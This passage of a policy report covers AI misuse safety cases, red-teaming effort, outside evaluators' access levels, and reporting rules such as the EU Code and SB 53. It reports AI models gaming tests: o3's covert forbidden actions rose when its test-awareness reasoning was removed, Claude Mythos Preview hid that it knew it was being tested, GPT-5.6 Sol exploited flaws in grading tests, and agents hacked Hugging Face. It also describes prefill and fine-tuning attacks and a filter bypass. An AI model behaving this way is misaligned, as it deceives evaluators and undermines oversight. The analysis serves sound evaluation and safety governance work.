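The fifth step is the one the example safety case carries out in detail. The principles call for a justification but leave the developer to work out how many hours of failed red-teaming would be enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the harm model as a way to set such thresholds, and says that developers can instead argue from a lack of ability or invest in society's defences.

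A developer could follow all five steps and still have no argument about stolen weights. Clymer and colleagues come closest to one when they claim that the safeguards will stay in place. Their evidence is the company's own policies and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove the safeguards. That judgement is hard to accept for a valuable model, since the criminals and spies whom Anthropic's security standard covers would remove most of the safeguards by taking a copy.

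### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that nobody knows how many people will attempt an attack. U is proportional to the number of attempts. In the GovAI example, the assistant adds about 700 expected deaths against a threshold of 1,000, so the conclusion fails if there are just over 40 per cent more attempts than the experts estimated. Expert estimates could easily be wrong by more than that. GovAI reports much debate among experts about how seriously to take lone attackers.

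Data from real misuse helps only a little. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological misuse. But Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, and it can't count attackers it didn't notice.

Clymer and colleagues accept that theirs is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They suggest cautious inputs, but warn that too much caution would cause false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. Their argument is persuasive when the model is used to compare two safeguards or to show which assumption matters most. It is much weaker when the estimate is close to T, because the decision to release then depends on a number that experts have largely guessed.

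*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later paper that models nine cyberattack scenarios, makes the guess easier to examine. It splits the frequency of attacks into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes, so a developer can ask separately whether AI brings in new attackers and whether it lets existing ones try more often. The example safety case fixes the total number of attempts, so it can't represent either effect.

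Critics can also object that paid red-teamers don't behave like real attackers, because they may get bored, hold shares in the company or lack a terrorist's patience. To address this, Clymer and colleagues have the company pay bonuses for successful attacks, drop contractors who do much worse than the others, and exclude anyone with a stake in the release. The red-teamers also get immediate scores for their answers, which a real novice would not, and can skip the hardest requests. Google DeepMind similarly suggests giving red-teamers full knowledge of the safeguards, or loosening the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

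These measures probably make a red-teamer more dangerous than a typical novice. But the safety case's claim is about averages, and one unusually talented user who publishes a jailbreak can help every novice. The company relies on bug bounties and continued testing to protect against that person, so the argument depends heavily on how quickly the company learns of new jailbreaks.

A monthly response is too slow for harms that take only a few requests or a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

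### The nearest real case

No developer appears to have published a full misuse safety case of this kind in 2026, with a numerical threshold and a harm model. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* applies methods from safety-critical industries and includes a case study on deceptive AI and weapons-related abilities, but it builds on theoretical sketches. Anthropic has published what one of its speakers, in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, calls its first attempt at a safety case for misalignment, but that concerns sabotage by the AI itself rather than misuse by people.

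For misuse, Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a safety case that states its assumptions. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic set out to assess its models' abilities together with its security controls and deployment safeguards. It expected to publish a new report every three to six months. Anthropic gives its overall conclusions as ratings such as "low" and "very low", which are harder to test than a number. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review of the August edition, Mowshowitz (2026) also finds it odd that the main threat models exclude cyberattacks.

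Anthropic's contractors worked for eleven months without the biological weapons filters, which shows how a claim that safeguards will stay in place can fail. The Next Web reports that the setting that disabled the filters also switched off the logging of flagged conversations, so the usual reviews could not reveal the gap. In the example safety case, the company would have had less than two months to notice.

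Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the conversations for harmful biological content, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low" because the February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. It also said that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

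A few contractors also exploited a flaw to get an API key, which let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Claude Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outsider's tip and contained it within 90 minutes, but the route had been open for several weeks.

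## How much access outside evaluators get

In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, the developer gives its red-teamers at least as much access as a real attacker would have. Outside evaluators, who test a model without working for its developer, may get less. The developer usually decides what they may do with the model, what they learn about it and how long they have.

A test by someone with less access than the attacker can show that a safety claim is false but not that it is true. For example, an evaluator who could only send direct requests to Kimi K3.1 Pro would find almost nothing wrong and miss the prefill attack that anyone with the weights can use. But if the model had helped with half of the direct requests, that limited access would have been enough to refute the claim.

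Time works the same way. Suppose a jailbreak takes an average of 200 hours to find and is equally likely to turn up in any hour. The chance that a team misses it after h hours is

e^(−h/200).

Three people working eight-hour days put in 72 hours over three days and have about a 70 per cent chance of missing it. Over 20 working days they put in 480 hours, and the chance falls to about 9 per cent.

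### Model access, information and time

There was no common way to describe what evaluators get until Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed one. They separate what an evaluator can do with the model, what the company tells the evaluator, and how long the work can last. They then combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level above it in this table:

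| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the company discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Query the model before release, read its raw reasoning, switch filters off, and use versions without refusal training | Topics in the training data, the system prompt, statements about its own test results, and how its filters work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Fine-tune on any data, see token probabilities and the filters' verdicts, and change how the model picks each token | Tool settings and detailed descriptions of its test methods | At least 20 business days |
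| AL3, "white-box" | Read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune towards any objective, and test the filters separately | A breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

More of one kind of access does not always make up for a lack of another. Documents are of little use to an evaluator without time to read them, and a hidden backdoor is hard to find through prompts even for someone who has seen all the training data. But access to token probabilities can make up for some lack of time. If a model gives a particular answer once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator who sees only the answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

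"Black-box" is a misleading name for AL1, because AL1 evaluators can switch off the filters or use a version without refusals, and ordinary customers can't. They therefore have more access than someone who attacks a chatbot with prompts, but less than a customer who can fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users have it. That is a sensible minimum for testing any claim about misuse.

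Other researchers use the same words differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues place ordinary fine-tuning at the grey-box level. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) lists fine-tuning, model versions without refusals, source code and company documents as "outside-the-box" access. "AL1" also has two meanings, because *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) borrows the three levels but moves raw reasoning and system prompts up to AL2.

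### "Appropriate" access in the EU Code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code does not specify what that involves. It allows for three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively.

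Charnock and colleagues present the match as their own reading, introducing it with "we believe". They warn that the Code is open to interpretation, that they had only public information about current access, and that a company using "best practice" may still not comply. They also infer part of AL1 from the Code's rules on monitoring after release, which require companies to give outsiders the model versions with the fewest safeguards. They reason that evaluators should get these versions before release too, since the security risks and costs are similar.

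The levels partly follow what companies already do, which is a weakness of this approach. No leading developer appears to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, so AL2 requires no further disclosure of that data. If regulators adopted the levels, companies could keep the standard low by withholding access.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, bases its case in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) on what the tests require. It wants "state of the art" access to include activations when evaluators study loss of control, which is when people can no longer rein in an AI system. It notes that the Code already lists activations and gradients among the access a company's own evaluators should have where appropriate. Charnock and colleagues describe the Code's "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology. That description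 seems to support Apollo's position, because researchers already use activations to test open-weight models.

### What evaluators have received

On time, even AL1 is more generous than much of current practice. Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, lists other published figures, which Claude Opus 4.6 gathered and the blogger spot-checked:

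| Model | Evaluator | Access or testing time before release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks of testing |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, for two versions |

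Many companies don't publish how long outside evaluators get, so the published figures may not be typical. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods, but AISI had three business days for Opus 4.6. Apollo first received a version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

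Some evaluators got more access in 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The assessment ran for 21 weekdays, from February 16 to March 16. METR was assessing the companies' internal use of AI, so it did not have to finish before a product launch.

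Outside evaluators now get versions without safeguards more often. OpenAI had already given them to some outside testers of GPT-5, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In June 2026, METR (2026) tested both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" one, again with access to raw reasoning. In SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, filters had hidden how rarely an early version refused, which showed why evaluators need versions both with and without safeguards.

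Activation access is much rarer. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January that no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model, and Apollo was still asking for it in May. Anthropic itself ran the published activation experiments on closed models that Apollo cites.

Companies can also refuse access altogether. In September, Anthropic reportedly withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release while giving it to similar US organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which cites the Financial Times, describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. Anthropic had given no public explanation, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

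### What deeper access can reveal

Deeper access lets evaluators find dangers they would miss with prompts alone, as the tampering experiments on open-weight models showed. It can also prevent false alarms, because evaluators with more time and information can repeat a surprising test and check whether they misunderstood the result.

Apollo's main argument concerns models that recognise a test and behave better during it. Unlike with misuse, there may be no attacker whose access the evaluator could match. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert, forbidden actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. An evaluator who could only send prompts and read answers could not have run this experiment.

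Reading the model's written reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs in 6.5 per cent of cases that the model knew it was being tested but didn't say so. It wrote about being tested in only 0.8 per cent. The tools used to interpret activations may misread them, so these figures are better evidence that written reasoning misses something than of how much it misses. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have any access that a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the outside evaluators don't need it. Apollo would benefit from this rule, but so would readers, who otherwise have to trust the company's own account of such results.

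Greater access to a model doesn't make a weak test reliable. METR tried to measure the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. The model often cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement, even though it had access to the railfree version of the model and its raw reasoning.

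### Leaks, theft and staff time

Companies have good reasons to limit outside evaluators' access. An evaluator's notes on how to get past a filter would help an attacker, and a dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. Evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Long evaluations take up staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much in 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version on sale.

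Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert examined the security risks for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They held three workshops and consulted individual experts, involving 39 people in all, and identified seven categories of risk:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of how the company built it
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
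- access that continues after the evaluation ends

They then rated each type of access as a high, medium or low contributor to each risk. Permission to change the model's internals ranked as the most dangerous. Prompt access was among the safest, although someone could still use it to train a rival model on the model's answers.

The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and most of their real-world examples did not involve evaluators. The closest example is LLaMA, which Meta shared with approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a strong reason not to send evaluators a copy of the weights, but a weak reason not to let them work on the company's own machines.

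Most proposed remedies rely on this difference. A company can build an interface through which evaluators fine-tune a model or study its activations while the weights stay on its servers. It can also use secure enclaves, isolated hardware environments that protect the data inside them. Hurel and colleagues add vetting, session logs, hardware security keys, accounts that expire automatically, and contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison for evaluators and standard terms that both sides can reuse for each model.

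Charnock and colleagues conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach". This seems right for a large developer, since companies have offered most of the model access in AL2 before. AL3 is harder because some privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. Evaluators could instead work at the company's offices. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) preferred this arrangement in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* but considered it unfeasible at the time. In 2026, two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, so at least short visits are possible.

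Legal agreements can undermine the trust that outside testing is meant to create. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement to test GPT-5.6 Sol and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. METR says the review was informally limited to confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

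### What an evaluator should disclose

Readers can weigh an outside evaluation only if they can compare the evaluator's access with the attacker's. A report should therefore include:

- The version tested, which safeguards were on, and whether the company released the same version.
- Each thing the evaluator could do, such as write the system prompt, fine-tune the model or read its activations. Terms like "grey-box" are too ambiguous on their own.
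- What the company disclosed, and which parts the evaluator could check. For GPT-5, OpenAI assured METR that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings, which is weaker evidence than seeing those results.
- The dates of access, the working days spent testing and the number of people involved. Access that begins seven days before a launch may allow far fewer than seven days of testing.
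- Anything the evaluator wanted to test but couldn't, and anything outside the agreed scope.
- Who paid, and who could edit, redact or block the report. METR took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, for example, but METR also discloses that AI companies have given it free access and usage credits.

METR already follows much of this list. It opens its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) with a statement on redactions and explains that earlier incidents and OpenAI's planned fixes were out of scope. In its February to March assessment, METR admits it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central to its conclusions.

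Companies in that assessment could also withdraw, without METR telling the public, until they approved the use of their confidential information. If companies with worse results are more likely to withdraw, the published evaluations will make the industry look safer than it is. Individual reports can't correct for this, so readers would need a public record of evaluations that were started but never published.

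## Standards for reporting attacker access

Outside evaluators like METR decide for themselves how fully to describe their access. Developers have less freedom, because Europe and California now have rules on what a company must report about its most powerful models. None of these rules requires a complete claim, which would state the attacker's access and effort, the harm, and its probability. But the rules include some of these elements, as do several voluntary guidelines and research proposals.

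### A detailed report for the regulator

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with attackers. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek are not listed.

A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must normally send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must justify the company's view that the remaining risks are acceptable and describe how it tested the model. The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it in the company's own risk scenarios. If a scenario involves a criminal who can retrain the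 model, testing with prompts alone would not be enough, and the company would need a test like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

However, the company writes the scenarios, so it can still choose a weak attacker. The Code also does not require testers to know the defence and adapt to it. It does require "state-of-the-art" methods, and a company would struggle to defend a list of old jailbreaks as state of the art now that Nasr and colleagues have shown how misleading fixed attacks can be. But a company could dispute this interpretation.

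The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks as examples of such pressure. What counts as sufficient depends partly on how the company releases the model. For a chatbot with no fine-tuning service, resisting jailbreaks may be enough. A company that publishes the weights has to expect others to retrain the model, which seriously damaged refusals in all 21 models in TamperBench. Because the company can't rely on refusals, it would probably have to argue that the model lacks dangerous skills.

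Two other requirements cover information that system cards often leave out. The company must compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers bring out the model's full abilities, so a single combined refusal rate is not enough. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and update the report if one of them occurs.

The Code is most specific about theft. A signatory must set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its security should stop. These must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, which is close to level 3 on RAND's scale. They must also include insiders, including senior managers and AI models that copy themselves. The Code's list is wider than that of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excluded employees who could get access to the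 weights, but the Code doesn't specify how skilled an insider the company has to stop.

These security duties end when the company publishes the weights. They also don't apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public, so each strong open-weight release exempts more models.

The AI Office receives the full Model Report, but the company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The company can remove details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. A customer comparing two chatbots may therefore learn nothing about the attackers that either company considered.

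### A short report for the public

California, by contrast, requires less detail but makes more of it public. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

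The summaries, which a developer may put in its system card, must cover the assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The reporting rules don't mention what an attacker could control, whether the testers adapted their attacks, how long they tried or which safeguards were on. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had assessed biological misuse, found the risk low and involved two outside organisations.

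Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", but they don't have to say which parties they expect to stop. Because they must follow the framework they publish, they have a reason to keep it vague. A promise of "strong security" is much harder to break than a promise to stop a ten-person criminal group.

Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to exclude more insiders came before the law. Under the law, calling that change "a minor revision", as Anthropic did, would matter legally, because only material changes need a published justification.

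The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. This could apply to a company that cites its refusal rate as evidence that a stolen copy of its model would be safe, even though it knows that its filters are responsible for nearly all refusals. The prohibition is less useful when a company reports a refusal rate without specifying the attacker's access. The rate is usually accurate for some level of access, and the company can say that it meant only that level.

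Europe and California also differ on when a company must report a theft. Under the EU Code, a company must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes theft of the weights. SB 53 counts unauthorised access to the weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A company whose weights were stolen without known harm might have no duty to tell the state, even though its published claims about misuse would no longer cover everyone who has the model.

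The choice of baseline, R₀ in the earlier formulas, also differs. SB 53 excludes risk from information that is already public in a similar form, such as in a textbook, but the source can't be another foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model such as Claude or Kimi). OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their open-weight models with other open-weight models, and that comparison would not qualify a developer for this exclusion.

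### Voluntary guidance

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second public draft of a set of voluntary guidelines, covers only the risk that a model adds. Its seven objectives include protecting a model from unauthorised access, measuring the risk of misuse and disclosing how the organisation manages it.

The draft gives two reasons why attackers are hard to describe. An organisation may lack the time, resources, infrastructure or specialist knowledge that a real attacker would have. Some realistic tests would also be dangerous or unethical, such as making a volatile substance to find out whether the model's instructions work. A developer should therefore describe the attacker it simulated and say how a real one might differ.

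NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning classifies them by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which they happen. Developers could use its terms in their model cards, but the taxonomy does not require them to report anything.

The UK AI Security Institute turned its principles for evaluating safeguards into a template of questions for developers. In the first step, developers state what the safeguards must prevent, but they have a lot of freedom in how they answer. A careful developer will describe the attacker's access and effort, but an answer as vague as "malicious users" also technically counts as describing an attacker.

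STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers tests of models' chemical and biological abilities. It recommends that developers state which model version they tested and which safeguards were active. Following this recommendation would clear up much of the confusion between versions in recent system cards. But STREAM is designed for tests of what a model can do, so it is less useful for claims that safeguards will withstand an attack.

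### Results with and without safeguards

FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* proposes that every company report both what its model can do before safeguards are added and how well the finished product resists attack. At the time, OpenAI had published both for its o1 model. Anthropic had published only the pre-safeguard results for Claude 3.5, and Google had published only the attack-resistance results for Gemini 1.5.

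FAR.AI illustrated the idea with four models. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated the models' knowledge with chemistry questions from WMDP, which are mild enough not to set off filters. It then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone building a chemical weapon and measured how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered | FAR.AI's reading |
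|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Appears safe behind an API if the weights stay secure |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Needs stronger safeguards |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps even with broader access |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Lower risk, perhaps even with broader access |

FAR.AI used cut-offs of 60 per cent for knowledge and 20 per cent for compliance, and acknowledges that both are arbitrary. The most useful comparison is between o1 and the last two models. All three refused most dangerous requests, so reporting only the refusal rates would have made them look alike. Judging by the knowledge scores, a thief would gain more from o1.

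The suggestion about broader access is weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only 5 points below an arbitrary cut-off, and a customer who could fine-tune it might teach it the missing chemistry. The case study also mentions no jailbreaks, although FAR.AI recommends testing safeguards under attack. Its compliance rates are therefore little evidence of how a model would respond to someone who does more than make a plain request.

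Together, the two results can set limits for attackers whom nobody tested. Let r₁ be the true success rate of someone who faces every safeguard, and r₀ that of someone who faces none. An attacker who gets past some of the safeguards has a success rate r such that

r₁ ≤ r ≤ r₀.

If an attacker's success rate is 1 per cent with safeguards (r₁) and 90 per cent without them (r₀), safety depends almost entirely on the safeguards. If r₀ is only 3 per cent, even a complete failure of the safeguards would change little. However, r₀ is not an upper limit for an attacker who retrains the model, because training can add skills that the original lacked. A developer who offers fine-tuning or publishes weights therefore needs a third result, from a version that testers have deliberately made more dangerous. All the measured rates may be too low, since testers rarely find the best attack.

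### A security section for model cards

The original design for model cards, from 2019, has nine sections and none on security. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, proposes a tenth, with five parts:

- **Risk analysis:** how many people will have access to the model, at which levels, and what an attacker could gain.
- **Training and evaluation data:** where the data came from and whether the developer checked it for tampering.
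- **Model security:** protections applied to the model itself.
- **Stealing and inference attacks:** limits on the number of queries, monitoring of users, and ordinary IT security.
- **Security testing:** whether anyone has attacked the model as a test, and the results.

The first part comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a description of the attacker, because a developer filling it in must list who has which kind of access. Appel focuses mainly on attacks on the model and its data, such as poisoned training data or theft, and less on people who want the model's help to hurt somebody else. A card could therefore have a complete security section but no record of how long the testers spent trying to jailbreak the model.

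### Three questions for audit papers

Researchers can fail to specify the attacker as easily as companies can. In 2026, two teams discovered that they had assumed different attackers for the same auditing method. One team suggested in June that researchers should state in every audit paper when an attacker can act, what they can access, and what they know, including whether they can adapt to the audit.

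The usual definition of a threat model already includes the questions about access and knowledge, but the question about timing is a useful addition. Suppose a host tests a customer's fine-tuned model and approves it. That result covers a customer who trains the model once, before the test. It no longer applies if the customer can train the model again afterwards, because an attacker would then have the same access at a different time. Timing also matters for system-level safeguards, as when Anthropic's contractors used models without the biological weapons filters for eleven months.

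### What each document covers

This table compares the documents that developers could follow when writing a card. "Silent" means the document has no specific provision on the point.

| Document | Attacker's access | Can the attacker adapt? | Effort | Version tested | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Required in part, through risk scenarios and matching tests | Silent, but tests must be "state-of-the-art" | Required in part: a minimum for outside thieves, no hours for jailbreaks | Required | Required, including which thieves |
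| California Legislature, SB 53 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent on which safeguards were on | Required, but not which thieves |
| UK institute's principles | Recommended, as part of describing attackers | Recommended only if the developer treats it as an assumption | Recommended only if the developer treats it as an assumption | Not a separate step | Silent |
| *Mind the Mitigation Gap* | Silent | Recommended in part: tests under attack | Silent | Recommended: with and without safeguards | Silent, except as a reason to test without safeguards |
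| Appel | Recommended | Silent | Silent, apart from query limits | Already part of ordinary model cards | Recommended |

Effort and adaptivity have the weakest coverage, although readers can't interpret a clean result like Claude Fable 5's on FAR.AI's leaderboard without them.

### A statement that a card could carry

None of these documents asks for everything in one place, but their common elements fit into a short statement. The following version is a synthesis of them, not an existing standard:

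1. The harm, and the result that would have stopped the release.
2. What the attacker can control and see, what they know, and when they can act.
3. How long the testers tried, what they spent, and whether they adapted their attacks.
4. Who tested which version and when, with results for all safeguards on and all safeguards off.
5. Which thieves the company's security should stop, or the fact that the weights are public.
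6. What would make the claim void.

The first item includes a pass mark because of advice in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025). The paper advises evaluators to start from the decision a test will inform, then work out the threat, the skills it requires and the level at which those skills become dangerous. It recommends that experts set that level while they design the test, not after they see the results.

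For an invented hosted model called Heron, the statement might read:

*Heron should not give members of the public sustained help with biological weapons. We would not have released it if testers had found a universal jailbreak that we could not fix. In August 2026 five outside specialists attacked the release version for 600 hours. They could write every part of the input except the start of the answer, knew how our filters work and adapted their attacks. They found no universal jailbreak. With all safeguards on, Heron helped with 1 per cent of their harmful requests. A version without safeguards helped with 90 per cent. Customers cannot fine-tune Heron. Our security should stop criminal groups with up to $1 million, but not a state that targets us. This claim is void if we offer prefill or fine-tuning, if anyone gets access without the filters, if a universal jailbreak stays public for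 more than a week before we fix it, or if the weights leak.*

The statement for Sparrow, an invented open-weight model, has to be quite different:

*Anyone can download Sparrow, write the start of its answers, alter its activations or retrain it. It refuses 98 per cent of plain harmful requests, but we do not rely on this for security. We claim that Sparrow cannot guide a novice through making a biological weapon, even after retraining. In August 2026 our own specialists spent four weeks and $50,000 on computing to make it as dangerous as they could. That version refused almost nothing and found 24 per cent of the errors in a set of unpublished laboratory protocols. We had decided not to publish the weights if it found 35 per cent. The claim is void if someone produces a version that passes 35 per cent, or if new tools or training methods make such a version likely. We cannot recall copies.*

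A new interface could affect the claim about Sparrow. For example, software that lets Sparrow search scientific papers could give it knowledge it lacks. A public jailbreak would not affect the claim, because the company already assumes that attackers can remove Sparrow's refusals. A leak can't affect it either, because the weights are already public.

The two companies also have different options when their claims fail. Heron's owner can fix a jailbreak or shut down the service, but it can do neither to a stolen copy, so after a leak the relevant figure is 90 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Sparrow's owner can only warn people and be more careful with its next model. The last item of the statement is therefore a safety measure if the model is hosted, but little more than a warning if it is open.

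### Objections to disclosure

Appel acknowledges that attackers can read security documentation too. The access rules reveal little, but Heron's other figures are more sensitive. A thief can infer from the 90 per cent figure that the weights are worth stealing, and an attacker can use the 600-hour figure to compare Heron with rivals and pick the one that specialists tested least.

The best way to handle sensitive figures is to give them to a regulator and publish a coarser version. At a minimum, FAR.AI accepts a company saying only whether the model exceeds a threshold set in advance. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as they describe what they removed, justify the redactions and keep the original for five years. This approach works well in Europe, where the AI Office sees the full report. It works less well for customers, who still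 can't see the figures, and in places with no regulator to receive them.

A statement could also become a form that companies fill in without thinking. Appel cites research that found fewer than half the models studied had a model card, and fewer than 20 per cent of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Some people would be filling in a section they don't understand. In another study Appel cites, almost two thirds of the machine-learning practitioners interviewed rated security as important, but 24 per cent had not heard of any of the common attacks the researchers mentioned.

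A fixed form makes gaps visible. If the line for testing hours is blank, a journalist or customer can ask why. Specific entries are also easier to disprove than adjectives, and a false figure could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, whereas calling a system "robust" probably wouldn't. But a company can fill in every line truthfully after 600 hours of poor testing, and outsiders would struggle to tell that the testing was poor. Appel suggests an experiment that might settle whether the paperwork helps. An organisation would make the security section compulsory for some of its teams but not others, then run the same attacks on both groups' systems.

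The numbers may look more exact than they are. Heron's testers found no universal jailbreak in 600 hours. By the rule of three, this supports an average search time of at least 200 hours for attackers no better than the testers. It doesn't mean that someone with 40 hours will fail. If the average is 200 hours and the chance of success stays constant, that person's chance is

1 − e^(−40/200) ≈ 18 per cent.

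Heron's owner would need about 12,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak to support a claim that the risk from the same person is at most 1 per cent. A reader who sees "600 hours, no universal jailbreak" would probably guess that the risk is far lower than 18 per cent.

Leaving out the hours would not solve this problem, because readers would have nothing to calculate with. The company could print the 18 per cent beside the 600 hours, or use a verbal rating such as "moderate", which the EU Code allows. But even the 18 per cent depends on a comparison between testers and attackers that nobody can check, and NIST warns that organisations may be unable to imitate real attackers accurately. The figure is useful for comparing two models that the same people tested in the same way, but it is much less reliable as a forecast of what criminals will achieve.

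Small developers have the most reason to object to the cost of testing. At an assumed $100 an hour, 600 hours costs $60,000 and 12,000 hours costs $1.2 million. But writing the statement costs almost nothing, and a company that can't afford the tests can write "not tested", which is more informative than saying nothing. The EU Code already lets smaller companies put less detail in their Model Reports, and SB 53 doesn't require developers with revenue of $500 million or less to publish risk summaries.

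These allowances are hard to justify for open-weight models, because a small company's model can be as useful to an attacker as a large company's, and nobody can withdraw it once the weights are published. A developer that reports "not tested" for such a model may be honest, but it has a poor basis for publishing the weights. In SB 53, the California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem, stating that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that the state may then need further legislation.
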